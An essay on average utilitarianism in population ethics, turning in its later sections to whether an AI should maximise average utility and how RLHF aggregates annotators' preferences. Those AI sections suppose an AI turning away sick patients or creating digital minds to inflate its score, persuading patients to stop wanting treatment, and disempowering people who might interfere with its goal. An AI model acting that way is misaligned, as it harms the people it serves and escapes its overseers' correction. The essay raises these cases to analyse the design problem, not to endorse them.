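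Hurka's main point was that "average utilitarianism" can refer to several theories. A utilitarian has to combine happiness across people and across times, and can sum or average at either stage. The results also depend on which stage comes first. The view examined so far sums the happiness in each life and then averages across lives. Another version averages the happiness of everyone alive at each moment and then sums these averages over all of history. On that version, extinction would be a disaster, because the average would drop from a large number to zero at every future moment. The happiness of the ancient Egyptians would also no longer matter to decisions about births today.

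Summing momentary averages has other problems. It favours killing people who are less happy than average, a problem that averaging over whole lives avoids. It also implies a repugnant conclusion about time, that a long enough history in which average happiness is always barely positive is better than a shorter, splendid one. And Hurka asks what justifies averaging across people while summing across times, since the two problems have the same form. One could reply by averaging across both, but if we take the average moment of each life and then average across lives, it becomes better for someone who has enjoyed 1,000 units of happiness a year to die than to go on enjoying 900.

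Hurka didn't defend any of these theories. Grill, however, defends a view that combines parts of two of them. We assign each life to the period in which it begins, such as a year, calculate the average lifetime welfare of everyone born in that period, and add up the averages:

V = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ

Here a₁ is the average for the first period, a₂ for the second, and so on. Since the view uses lifetime welfare, an early death normally reduces a person's contribution. The welfare of ancient Egyptians doesn't affect the calculation, because each average covers only one period. Grill also considered counting a life in every year it spans, but then it could be good for a person with below-average welfare to die early and so count in fewer years.

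Like Hurka's second theory, Grill's has a repugnant conclusion about time. A century of births with a yearly average of 90 has a value of 9,000, while 10,000 years with an average of 1 have a value of 10,000. Grill considers this an unavoidable consequence of an attractive feature of the view, which is that it gives value to the survival of the population.

Tarsney and colleagues answer that Grill has escaped only the most literal version of the Egyptology objection, because the value of adding a life still depends on other lives that seem irrelevant, such as those of strangers born on another continent in the same year. Grill partly agrees. He finds it implausible that benefiting someone alive now should matter half as much because the population turns out to be twice as large as we thought. He is less troubled by this implication for future people. If we set up a trust fund that will help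 someone born in 2207, and then learn that twice as many people as expected will be born that year, he thinks our gift may well be worth half as much.

Adding up averages also creates a problem that neither average nor total utilitarianism has. Suppose Ann and Ben are born in the first year, with welfare of 10 and 6, and Cat is born in the second, with 2. The yearly averages are 8 and 2, for a value of 10. Now suppose Ben is born in the second year instead, and everyone's welfare is 1 lower. The first year's average is Ann's 9, and the second year's is 3, from Ben's 5 and Cat's 1, for a value of 12. The same three people exist and each is worse off, but the outcome counts as better. This seems a worse problem than the one Grill wanted to avoid.

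### A large background population

The Egyptians belong to what philosophers call the background population, the individuals whose existence and welfare a choice doesn't affect. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) examine what happens when this population far outnumbers the people a choice affects.

In the formula above, if N is much larger than n, then N + n is almost the same as N, and the change in the average is close to n(x − m)/N. Since N is the same whatever we do, we can rank our options by n(x − m) alone. Each new person then counts for the amount by which their welfare exceeds m, as on a critical-level view with m as the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas prove the general result that whenever the critical-level view ranks one option above another, average utilitarianism agrees if the background population is large enough.

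This takes away much of the average's advantage over the total. Suppose everyone in the background has a welfare of 0, and we can add either 1,000 people at 1 or 10 people at 90:

| People in the background | Average if we add 1,000 at 1 | Average if we add 10 at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.891 |
| 10,000 | 0.0909 | 0.0899 |

With no background population, average utilitarianism ranks the ten flourishing people far above the thousand whose lives are only slightly worth living. Once the background exceeds 8,900 people, it favours the thousand, as total utilitarianism does regardless of the background's size.

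The results are worse if the background average is below zero. Suppose the background population is enormous and its average welfare is −1. Adding people then raises the average roughly in proportion to their combined welfare above −1, which is 51 for one person at 50 and 100 for 1,000 people at −0.9. An average utilitarian therefore has to prefer creating a thousand people whose lives are not worth living to creating one person whose life is excellent.

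The size of the real background population depends on whose welfare counts. In a working-paper version of the article, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) estimated it using deliberately cautious assumptions. If only mammals have welfare, 100 billion of them have been alive at any time in the past 66 million years, and a tenth are replaced each year, then about 660 quadrillion have lived so far. Including all vertebrates over 500 million years raises the number to about 500 quintillion. Most of these animals were small and short-lived, so their average welfare was probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative. If so, average utilitarianism will closely resemble total utilitarianism in practice. Tarsney and Thomas admit that any claim about the welfare of these populations is very speculative, and that advanced civilisations elsewhere in the universe could change the average completely.

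The background remains large even if a mouse counts for less than a human. Tarsney and Thomas calculate that if we weight mammals by their lifespan and number of cortical neurons, and treat every non-human mammal as a mouse, the background is equivalent to about 23 trillion humans, thousands of times the number alive now. Excluding animals altogether makes more of a difference. Past humans still outnumber living ones by more than ten to one, but the critical level becomes the welfare of an average human life, which could be well above zero. In that case, average utilitarians would again oppose many births that total utilitarians welcome.

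Another way to shrink the background population is to count only people whose lives lie in our future. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the goal of making the world as a whole better, and that two people who follow the rule can frustrate each other's aims. Suppose Ann must create either a person with a welfare of 0, who will die before Ben makes his choice, or a person with a welfare of −1, who will live afterwards. Ben will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

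If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben will ignore that person and choose the one at 6, since 6 is a higher average than 5. If she creates the person at −1, Ben will have to include that person in his average. He will then choose the three people at 5, which gives an average of 3.5, over the one at 6, which gives 2.5. Ann averages over everyone involved, because they are all in her future. Her average is 3 if she creates the person at 0 and 3.5 if she creates the person at −1, so she creates the person at −1. But the person at 0 followed by the three at 5 would have been better by both their standards, with an average of 3.75 for Ann and 5 for Ben.

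The background population also affects how much average utilitarians should care about human extinction. Suppose that ten billion people are alive, and that 10¹⁷ more will live, with a welfare of 2 each, if humanity survives. We can either ensure survival or raise the welfare of everyone now alive from 1 to 1.5. With no background population, ensuring survival raises the average by 1 and helping those now alive raises it by 0.5, so survival is twice as valuable. With 10¹³ individuals at 0 in the background, survival is about 4,000 times as valuable, and with 10²⁰ it is about 40 million times as valuable.

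The same reasoning answers Hurka's case of the vanished winter. If countless animals bring the average close to zero, human lives with 90,000 units of happiness will raise it, so average utilitarianism gives no reason to want humanity to die out. But this answer depends on the animals having existed, and someone who thinks extinction would be bad because it would prevent happy lives won't want its badness to depend on how many animals have lived.

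### The chance that nobody else exists

The universe appears to contain so many welfare subjects that nobody can change the average by much, unless almost none of them are real. Tarsney (2021) uses this to argue against average utilitarianism in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*. He imagines an average utilitarian named Ava, who gives a probability of one in a billion to solipsism, the hypothesis that she is the only welfare subject and everyone else is a figment of her imagination. She thinks that if solipsism is false, there are 10¹⁸ welfare subjects. She can either take one unit of welfare for herself or give 1,000 units to each of 1,000 other people.

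The selfish option raises the average by 1 if she is alone and by almost nothing if she isn't. The altruistic option raises it by 10⁶/10¹⁸ = 10⁻¹² if other people exist and otherwise does nothing. The expected increases are:

Selfish: 10⁻⁹ × 1 + (1 − 10⁻⁹) × 10⁻¹⁸ ≈ 10⁻⁹

Altruistic: 10⁻⁹ × 0 + (1 − 10⁻⁹) × 10⁻¹² ≈ 10⁻¹²

If Ava maximises the expected average, she should keep the one unit, although she is almost certain that the altruistic option would do a million times more good. In general, if she assigns probability p to being alone and there are otherwise N welfare subjects, her own welfare gets about pN times as much weight as anyone else's, which here is a billion times as much. It doesn't matter whether she doubts that other people exist or only that they are conscious, because beings without welfare don't count in the average. A total utilitarian would choose the altruistic option,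 because its expected value is almost a million and that of keeping the unit is 1.

Even if the probability of solipsism is much less than one in a billion, it would have to be below about one in a trillion to make Ava altruistic in this example. Tarsney thinks that such confidence would be unreasonable. He argues that we should give at least a 10% chance to being fundamentally wrong about what the world is like, and at least a tenth of that to the alternatives philosophers have already thought of. Solipsism is one of those, and there don't seem to be millions of others that are equally plausible. He admits that these figures are guesswork, but the argument has a lot of room for error.

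Ignoring very small probabilities wouldn't solve the problem, because solipsism is only the most extreme case. Suppose an average utilitarian gives a 1% probability to there being 10²⁰ welfare subjects in all of history and 99% to there being 10⁵⁰. A given benefit raises the average 10³⁰ times as much in the smaller world. After allowing for the probabilities, the smaller world still gets about 10²⁸ times as much weight, so she should decide almost as if the less likely hypothesis were true.

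An average utilitarian can end up acting against the interests of the only person she affects. Suppose a coin toss determines whether Ann is the only person who ever lives or one of ten. A pill will raise her welfare by 3 if she is alone and lower it by 4 if she isn't, and will affect nobody else. The pill is a bad gamble for Ann, with an expected loss of 0.5. But the average rises by 3 if she is alone and falls by only 0.4 if she is one of ten, so the expected average rises by 1.3. Harsanyi's argument for averaging relied on respecting people's own interests under risk, but maximising the expected average fails to do this when the size of the population can vary.

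Average utilitarians could look for another way of dealing with risk. Teruji Thomas suggested dividing the expected total by the expected number of people. This removes Ava's reason for selfishness, but it can favour an option that is certain to turn out worse. Suppose a fair coin decides between these outcomes:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 person at 10 | 9 people at 20 |
| Option 2 | 9 people at 11 | 1 person at 21 |

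Option 2 has the higher average whether the coin lands heads or tails. Both options have an expected population of 5, but the expected total is 95 for option 1 and 60 for option 2. Option 1 therefore ranks higher under Thomas's rule, with a score of 19 to option 2's 12.

*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, appeals instead to the self-indication assumption, on which your existence supports hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they contain. If Ava accepts it, the hypothesis that 10¹⁸ subjects exist becomes 10¹⁸ times more probable relative to solipsism, whose probability falls from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻²⁷. The extra weight on her own welfare then becomes negligible, because pN is only 10⁻⁹. The arithmetic works, but the principle seems to favour hypotheses with infinitely many people over any with a finite number, and in an infinite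 population Ava almost certainly couldn't change the average at all.

Tarsney left three possibilities open. We can reject average utilitarianism, combine it with a special theory of decisions under risk, or accept that the best way to make the world better is to act selfishly. Hardly anyone will find the third option attractive, and every version of the second so far has serious drawbacks.

### Defending the average

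Pressman defends average utilitarianism while acknowledging a near consensus that it is absurd. He starts by observing that every theory of population ethics seems to have implications that are hard to accept. This is a reasonable defense, because an objection can't rule out the view if the alternatives are at least as bad. But it means we have to compare the objections to each theory, and there are many to average utilitarianism.

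Intermediate theories don't obviously do better. In 1983 Hurka described a "variable value" view, which multiplies average welfare by a factor that rises with the number of people, but more and more slowly, towards a limit. It resembles total utilitarianism for small populations and average utilitarianism for large ones. Tarsney and Thomas prove that it also behaves like a critical-level view when the background population is large enough. Tarsney's argument about solipsism applies to it too, although usually with less force.

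According to Tarsney and Thomas, Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson independently noticed that a theory can avoid the original repugnant conclusion and still, given a suitable background population, favour adding many lives barely worth living over adding a few excellent ones. Spears and Budolfson found this in a broader range of theories than average utilitarianism and its relatives. If nearly every theory has repugnant implications somewhere, we can't reject total utilitarianism just for having one. That makes the debate fairer, but it doesn't especially help average utilitarianism, whose main advantage was avoiding the repugnant conclusion.

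In 2021 Utilitas published "What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?", a joint statement by 29 philosophers and economists, including Spears, Budolfson, Tarsney, Greaves, Gustafsson and Broome. They held that the conclusion had received too much attention and that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of population ethics research. Some critics thought that philosophers should refute arguments rather than collect signatures against them, and many still believe that an acceptable theory has to avoid the conclusion. The statement helps average utilitarianism by discouraging people from dismissing a theory because of one counterintuitive case, but it also gives anyone who accepts it less reason to abandon total utilitarianism.

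A different defence appeals to the common intuition that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, argued that a version of average utilitarianism captures this intuition better than the idea that populations of different sizes are incommensurable. But he thought the view problematic, and suggested a version of total utilitarianism that avoids the repugnant conclusion. Ordinary average utilitarianism treats adding a person as neutral only if their welfare exactly equals the mean. If eight billion people have a mean welfare of 50, adding someone at 60 raises the average only slightly, but by almost as much as making an existing person better off by 10.

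Recent defenders tend to question whether the objections matter for politics. Crooked Timber's January 2026 post on Sidgwick treats John Stuart Mill as the last classical utilitarian and the total view as an error that Sidgwick introduced. If that history is right, average utilitarians have a better claim to the tradition than most people assume, but it doesn't answer the torture case. *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, another post on the blog, replies to Parfit more directly, arguing that his examples against the average depend on intuitions about situations that couldn't exist in an actual political community, such as a world with only one inhabitant.

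This is a good reply if average utilitarianism is only a guide to public policy. A government will never choose between one person in agony and a million, and it can compare schools or hospitals by their effect on average welfare without settling how many people there ought to be. But a general theory of which outcomes are better has to cover imaginary cases too, and some of the objections also arise in ordinary cases. Child benefit, for example, affects how many children are born, and to judge whether those births make things better, an average utilitarian has to compare the children's welfare with that of everyone who has ever lived.

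## Why average utility looks like a natural goal for an AI

A government guided by average welfare can ignore it when the answer seems absurd. An AI built to maximise the average would act on absurd answers too, which makes the imaginary cases harder to dismiss. Even so, some features of the average seem to suit an AI that serves many people at once.

### Who has proposed it

Explicit proposals to make average utility an AI's goal are hard to find. The closest to an early endorsement is a remark about maximising average utility in the comments on *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*. Other commenters attributed it to Yudkowsky, who was already writing about the risks of advanced AI. In a follow-up, apparently also his, he explained that he had taken "average" to mean an average over probabilities, but that he leaned towards average utilitarianism if the universe is very large or infinite.

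He had argued that if the universe is large enough for every possible person to exist somewhere, creating another person here doesn't give life to anyone who would otherwise have none, so we should focus on making lives good. He admitted he was confused about this, and it was a view about ethics, not a design for an AI. The goal he proposed for an AI, in work published in 2004, was "coherent extrapolated volition". *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes this as an integrated version of what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

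In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain about what those preferences are. For a machine that acts for many people, he uses Harsanyi's theorem, which leads to maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. If the weights are equal and the population is fixed, this is the same as maximising the average. But Russell treats decisions that change the number of people as a difficulty, so he isn't arguing for the average over the total.

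Most other writers on the subject are critics. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley mentions maximising average wellbeing as one possible objective and objects to it. The essay *Suicidal Compassion* criticises only the total view.

### One average over futures and people

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns which ones earn the most numerical reward. Since the results of an action are usually uncertain, the system aims for the highest expected reward, the average over possible results, weighted by probability. Gabriel argues that such a system will probably be easier to align with a moral theory that also maximises something under uncertainty, such as utilitarianism, than with one based on rights.

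Average utility suits an AI especially well because the AI can deal with uncertainty and with conflicts between people in a single calculation. Suppose an action has two equally likely results, which give Ann and Ben utilities of (10, 4) or (6, 8). The average is 7 in each case, so the expected average is 7. Averaging all four utilities at once gives the same number, which is the expected utility of someone equally likely to be Ann or Ben.

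But the calculation doesn't favour the average over its rivals. A programmer who prefers the priority view can make the reward the sum of the square roots of people's welfare, and the machine can maximise the expected value of that sum just as easily. Gabriel thinks it is harder to guarantee that the machine will respect rights. He concludes that the methods we use to build AI may influence which values we can give it. If so, the average is easy to program because of the methods we use, and that is no reason to think it is the right goal.

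The neat fit also disappears if the number of people can change. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with a single person at utility 10 and the other with nine people at 0. Averaging within each future and then across the two gives 5. Averaging all ten possible people at once gives 1. "The expected utility of a randomly drawn person" could mean either, so a programmer has to decide whether to draw a future first and then a person from it, or to draw from everyone who might exist.

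### Who is in the denominator

A machine that maximises total utility can raise its score by filling the world with people whose lives are barely worth living. Average utility doesn't go up just because there are more people. It also can't exceed the utility of the best life anyone could have, while total utility can grow as long as there is room for more people. That sounds reassuring to anyone worried about a powerful machine with a limitless goal.

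However, an average can also rise because the group being counted changes. Suppose an AI manages admissions at a clinic and aims for the highest average benefit to its patients. Ninety people with mild illnesses would each gain 8 from treatment, and ten with severe illnesses would each gain 2. If the clinic treats everyone, the average is 7.4. If it turns away the ten who are severely ill, the average rises to 8, although nobody is better off and ten people go without treatment. To prevent this, the AI must count everyone who asks for help in the average, whether or not it admits them. The ten who are turned away then count as 0, and the average falls to 7.2.

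An AI with more influence could change who exists. Suppose there are eight billion humans with an average welfare of 50, and a machine can easily create digital minds with a welfare of 100. If it creates 792 billion of them, the average rises to 99.5 without any human becoming better off. Doubling every human's welfare would have raised the average by 50 before the digital minds existed, but would add only 0.5 afterward. So adding lives does raise the average when the new lives are better than the existing ones, and the people the machine was built to serve then compete with a far larger group for its help.

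Designers could prevent this by averaging over a fixed list, such as everyone alive on the day the machine starts. If the average covers the lifetime welfare of everyone on the list, the machine can't improve its score by removing people from the list or by creating people outside it. But a child born the next day would count for nothing, and the machine would accept any harm to her for the slightest benefit to someone on the list. Designers could add rules to protect later generations, but those rules would not come from the average. Once the list is fixed, the average is the total divided by a constant, so it loses its apparent advantage over the total.

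Including everyone in the universe brings back the problem of the ancient Egyptians on a larger scale. A commenter on the post *Reframing Average Utilitarianism* objected that whether humanity should end itself would then depend on whether blissfully happy aliens live in a distant supercluster. Unlike a philosopher, an AI that maximises the average needs an estimate of how many aliens there are and how happy they are, and a change in that estimate could change whether it counts more human lives as good or bad.

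### Unanimous preferences and different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem seems to offer a firmer reason to maximise an average. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers apply it to AI. If an AI and the people it serves satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the AI respects the people's unanimous preferences, it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. The equal-chance argument can then justify equal weights.

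As the bet on the horse showed, the theorem requires everyone to have the same beliefs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Andrew Critch and Russell for this point. The requirement matters for an AI that serves people who disagree. Suppose Ann and Ben share an AI that will have 100 units of a resource to divide between them next year, and x units give either of them a welfare of √x. Ann is 90% sure there will be a drought, and Ben is 90% sure there won't. A drought wouldn't change how much welfare either of them gets from the units.

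If the AI gives their welfare equal, fixed weights, each gets 50 units and a welfare of 7.07. If it instead promises all 100 units to Ann if there is a drought and to Ben if there isn't, each thinks they have a 90% chance of a welfare of 10. Each therefore expects a welfare of 9 and prefers the bet. No fixed weights can match this, because under them the AI divides the units the same way whatever the weather. A welfare of 9 takes 81 units, and the AI doesn't have enough to give that many to both.

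Critch and his colleagues showed that to make the most of such disagreements, an AI has to change people's weights as events unfold, multiplying each person's original weight by the probability they gave to what actually happened. If there is a drought, Ann's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Ben's by 0.1, so her welfare counts nine times as much as his. The AI then gives her 98.8 units and him 1.2. Beforehand, each of them expected slightly more welfare from this policy than from the winner-takes-all bet. If Ann wins a second bet on the same terms, her welfare will count 81 times as much as Ben's.

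An average utilitarian should reject this policy. It lowers average welfare from 7.07 to 5.52, whether or not there is a drought, and penalises people for being misinformed. The AI could instead tell Ann and Ben what it knows about the weather. If both accepted its forecast of a 50% chance of drought, each would expect a welfare of only 5.52 under the policy and would prefer equal shares.

But people don't always believe forecasts, and rivals who distrust each other may have to agree on a shared AI before they can settle their disagreements. The bet gives both sides a reason to agree. A designer therefore has to choose between maximising average welfare by the AI's own estimates and doing what everyone prefers given their own beliefs. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't support maximising the average in this case, because it assumes that an option everyone prefers is better, and here everyone prefers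 the bet.

### Rescaled and exaggerated utilities

Even if Ann and Ben agree about the facts, the AI has to put their utilities on a common scale. Suppose they share a car, and having it this weekend is worth 6 to Ann and 4 to Ben. Giving it to Ann produces an average gain of 3, and giving it to Ben produces 2. If Ben doubles his numbers and reports 8, the AI will give him the car, and the true average gain will fall from 3 to 2. The doubled numbers represent his preferences just as well, so the AI can't tell from them that he exaggerated.

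One remedy is to scale everyone's utilities from 0 to 1, which mostly rules out super-beneficiaries. This stops Ben from benefiting by doubling his numbers, but if the only question is who gets the car, the scaled utilities no longer show that Ann would gain more.

Rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range can also be unfair to people who are capable of greater suffering. Suppose a good meal adds 1 unit each to Ann's and Ben's welfare. Ann's worst and best outcomes are 10 units apart, while Ben's are 100 apart because he could become far more miserable than she could. If we rescale both ranges to 1 unit, the meal counts as 0.1 for Ann but only 0.01 for Ben.

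People can also exaggerate within a fixed range. Suppose Ann and Ben ask an AI to choose a holiday for them, and their true utilities are:

| | Mountains | Seaside | Staying at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0 |

If both are honest, they go to the seaside. But if Ann claims that the seaside is worth only 0.4 to her, its reported average falls to 0.7 and the AI chooses the mountains. Ann gains 0.2 and Ben loses 0.5. Ben could respond by claiming that the mountains are worth nothing to him, which would send them back to the seaside. When everyone reports strategically, the AI learns little about anyone's welfare.

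Economists have a partial solution that builds on work by Vickrey. Whoever gets the car pays what the other person said it was worth to them. If Ben falsely claims that it is worth 8, he gets the car but has to pay 6 for something worth 4 to him, so he would have done better to be honest. But people usually pay in money, so a rich person can outbid a poor one who would benefit more. The car may then not go where it would raise average welfare most.

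Some comparisons between people are still possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who could avoid a slight inconvenience by not wearing a mask, but would make another person severely ill. We should clearly give more weight to avoiding the illness, even without exact numbers. They argue that such comparisons need a moral justification, which utility theory doesn't provide. An AI might handle many conflicts well with rough comparisons, but in close cases like the shared car, the choice of scale could decide who wins.

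### Changing what people want

A capable AI could also raise average utility without giving people any more of what they originally wanted. Suppose a thousand people are waiting for hip operations, and they average 4 on a scale of how fully their preferences are satisfied. Operating on everyone would raise the average to 8 but would be expensive. If the AI could persuade them to want a quiet life in a chair instead, the average might also rise to 8 for almost nothing. An AI that counts only satisfied preferences, and has other uses for the money, would persuade them instead of operating.

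Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a less deliberate version of this. People's preferences adapt to their circumstances, including oppressive or addictive ones, and a system that optimises for current preferences may shift them in undesirable ways. Someone who has adjusted to having little might say she is satisfied, and an AI that accepts her answer will have no reason to help her.

An obvious solution is to judge the results by what people wanted before the AI influenced them, but this ignores the good reasons people can have for changing their minds. The patients originally wanted to walk, so persuading them to sit would no longer count as success. But a man who has never cared for music might take up the piano and come to love it, and an AI that used only his original preferences would have no reason to help him practise.

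Another proposal is to satisfy the preferences that people would have if they were better informed. This works when people change their minds because they have learned something. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some changes come from drift, deliberate choice or a new way of life, and leave a person no better informed. To deal with these, the AI would need to distinguish legitimate influence from manipulation, and it isn't obvious where to draw the line.

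Total utility has the same weakness as average utility. A different theory of welfare could help. If being able to walk is good for people whether or not they want it, talking the patients out of wanting it doesn't make them better off. But the AI still has to measure welfare, and if it relies on what people tell it, it can raise its score by changing what they say.

### Making the objective uncertain

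Eckersley thinks that we shouldn't give an AI any complete ranking of outcomes when it makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives. He relies on impossibility theorems in population ethics, which show that no complete ranking satisfies a set of principles that each seem hard to deny. The simplest one he describes, from Arrhenius, has four principles. Roughly, they are:

- There is some population of very happy people that is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
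- If enough badly off people live alongside a group of better-off people, it would be at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, somewhere between the two levels.
- If two populations are the same size, everyone in the first is equally well off, and all of them are better off than anyone in the second, then the first is better.
- Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.

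Total utilitarianism violates the first principle. Average utilitarianism satisfies the first three but violates the fourth. For example, if ten people each rise from a utility of 50 to 51 and ten others join them at 5, average utility falls from 50 to 28.

Letting the AI learn its ranking from people doesn't avoid the problem, since any complete ranking it learns will violate at least one principle. Mixing the average with the total doesn't avoid it either. Suppose we add the average to the total divided by eight billion, which is roughly today's population. With eight billion people at 50, each part contributes 50. But with 800 billion people at 5, the average contributes 5 and the total contributes 500. As the population grows, the mixture behaves more and more like the total.

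Eckersley's own solution is to make the AI uncertain, for example by letting it treat some outcomes as incomparable. He proves that at least two of the four principles must be left open, because if only one were, the other three would together settle the comparison in the wrong direction.

The other way is to give each comparison a probability. Any complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating them must add up to at least 1. At least one principle therefore has at least a 25% chance of being violated. More generally, if n + 1 principles cannot all be satisfied, at least one has a probability of at least 1/(n + 1) of being violated. An uncertain AI could act when one option is clearly more likely to be best than any other, and otherwise ask a human to decide.

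He also conjectures that uncertainty about its goal would make a powerful AI safer. An AI that is certain of an open-ended goal has a reason to disempower anyone who might interfere, while an uncertain one might tolerate people with other aims. He offers no proof, and I doubt that uncertainty alone would be enough. An AI could be unsure whether to maximise average or total utility and still be sure that controlling more resources would help with both.

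The theorems are a good reason not to let an AI use average utility alone to decide how many people should exist. They matter less when the AI only has to divide something among a fixed group, because average utilitarianism's conflict with the fourth principle doesn't arise there. Eckersley expects similar contradictions between other goals, such as freedom and fairness, and points out that even a system for allocating doctors' time affects how long people live and whether they have children. But if two patients need the same dose immediately and the AI refers the choice to a human, the human still has to choose between them.

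### Principles people could agree on

Gabriel objects to programming any single moral theory into a powerful AI, even a true one, because reasonable people would still disagree with it and the AI would impose it on them. He thinks we should look for principles that people with different values could accept as fair. He suggests finding them by starting from widely shared ideas such as human rights, asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, or using voting and public discussion.

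The veil of ignorance is a variation on the argument that led Harsanyi to average utility, but Gabriel expects a different result. He suggests that people who didn't know their wealth or social standing might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out, and might even insist that AI do the most for whoever is worst off. Harsanyi and Rawls had a similar disagreement, so designers can't choose a goal for AI just by asking what people would want behind the veil.

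Human rights have broader support, but they don't settle every conflict. A right not to be harmed forbids an AI from stealing Ben's medicine for Ann, but it doesn't determine which of them should get a dose that belongs to neither. Gabriel acknowledges that rights against harm leave many decisions open, and that rights to goods such as health care offer more guidance but have less global support.

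Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target of alignment. They point out that what people tell an AI they prefer can differ from what is good for them and from what they think is right. For example, most users might say they would enjoy an AI that could generate copyrighted stories, while believing it shouldn't. Adding up their answers would count their enjoyment but not their moral judgement.

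They propose that each AI follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. Suppose Ann asks her AI assistant to help her rent a flat that Ben also wants. An assistant that maximised average welfare might recommend Ben to the landlord if he would benefit more. A good assistant would make the best honest case for Ann without sabotaging Ben's application. The landlord or a housing authority could then choose between them under different rules from the assistant's.

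They also argue that no single AI could realistically maximise everyone's preferences. It would have to discover what billions of people want and plan production for all of them, which markets can sometimes do with far less computation. No developer able to build such an AI would have an incentive to make it impartial, and concentrating so much power would be dangerous. These are strong objections to one AI running the world, but they don't rule out averaging benefits over the patients of one hospital.

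Negotiated standards also have a problem with zero-sum conflicts, because people who start with more can hold out for better terms, as we saw with the Nash rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore say that the initial bargaining position must be fair, or that everyone should be able to justify the standards to everyone else. Either requirement again raises the question of how to compare Ann's claims with Ben's, although people may find it easier to agree on a rule for renting flats than on a ranking of all possible outcomes.

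An average utilitarian could accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the procedure an AI follows from the standard we use to judge the results. If assistants loyal to their users lead to higher average welfare than assistants that try to maximise it, an average utilitarian should want loyal assistants. But the views can still conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over the use of their work. Suppose a million readers would each gain 1 unit of welfare from an AI's copies of a novelist's stories, and she would lose 1,000. An average utilitarian would uphold her veto only if it had other benefits, such as encouraging people to write.

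## What an AI trained on many people's preferences maximises

Most AI assistants learn from people's choices between pairs of responses, so nobody has to write down how to weigh one person's preferences against another's. But people disagree about which responses are better, so the training still has to combine their preferences. It may not favour the response with the highest average utility, even if the developer has unlimited data.

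### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Developers call the standard method reinforcement learning from human feedback. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe how it works. For each prompt, a person known as an annotator sees two responses and picks the better one. The developer pools the choices of many annotators and fits a reward model, which gives every response a score. The scores have to predict the annotators' choices according to the Bradley–Terry formula:

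Probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. The formula predicts that annotators will choose A half the time if the scores are equal, 73% of the time if A's score is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. If A and B are the only responses and A wins 75% of the comparisons, A's fitted score is about 1.1 higher than B's. Only the gap between the scores matters, since adding the same number to both changes none of the predictions.

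The developer then trains the assistant to give responses with high scores, subject to a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(k × score), where k is higher if the penalty is weaker. Suppose A and B were equally likely before training and A's score is 0.1 higher. With a k of 1, the assistant now gives A 52% of the time. With a k of 30, it gives A 95% of the time, so a small lead in score can decide which response almost everyone gets.

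The scores are only estimates of what people want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that training can raise an assistant's scores without raising people's utility to match, because the assistant starts to give responses unlike those annotators compared. This could happen even if everyone had the same preferences.

Disagreement among users is a separate problem. An assistant's "policy" is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible response. If all users share one policy, making response A more likely makes response B less likely, so users who want different responses are in conflict, much as Ann and Ben were when they had to take the same holiday.

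### A majority with weak preferences

Suppose A is a short technical answer to a question, and B is a longer answer that explains the terms. For 60% of users, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.8, because they find the explanations slightly tedious. The other 40% can't follow A at all, so for them A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. The average utility is 0.60 for A and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.88 for B.

If everyone always chooses the response they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. But people's choices are partly random, and someone who barely prefers A will sometimes choose B. We can describe this by using the Bradley–Terry formula for each person separately:

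Probability that a person chooses A = 1 / (1 + e^−s(u(A) − u(B)))

Here u(A) and u(B) are the person's own utilities, and s is the sensitivity of their choices to the difference. A higher s means less noise. The pooled results depend heavily on s:

| Sensitivity | How often the 60% choose A | How often the 40% choose A | A's share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 27% | 44% |
| 10 | 88% | Less than 0.01% | 53% |
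| No noise | 100% | 0% | 60% |

With a sensitivity of 1, B wins most comparisons and gets the higher score, as it should by average utility, but A does when the sensitivity is above about 8. Noise in people's choices helps because how often they choose an option then depends on how strongly they prefer it. At a sensitivity of 1, the majority choose almost at random, while the minority choose B nearly three times out of four.

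When the sensitivity s is small, a person's chance of choosing A is roughly ½ + s × (u(A) − u(B))/4. Averaging this over everyone gives ½ plus s/4 times the mean difference in utility, so A's share of the comparisons is above half exactly when A has the higher average utility. In the example, the mean difference is −0.28, which predicts a share of 43% at s = 1, close to the actual 44%. The approximation fails when s is large because the chance of choosing B can't exceed 100%. At s = 10, someone who prefers B by 0.5 already chooses it 99% of the time, so a preference twice as strong makes almost no difference.

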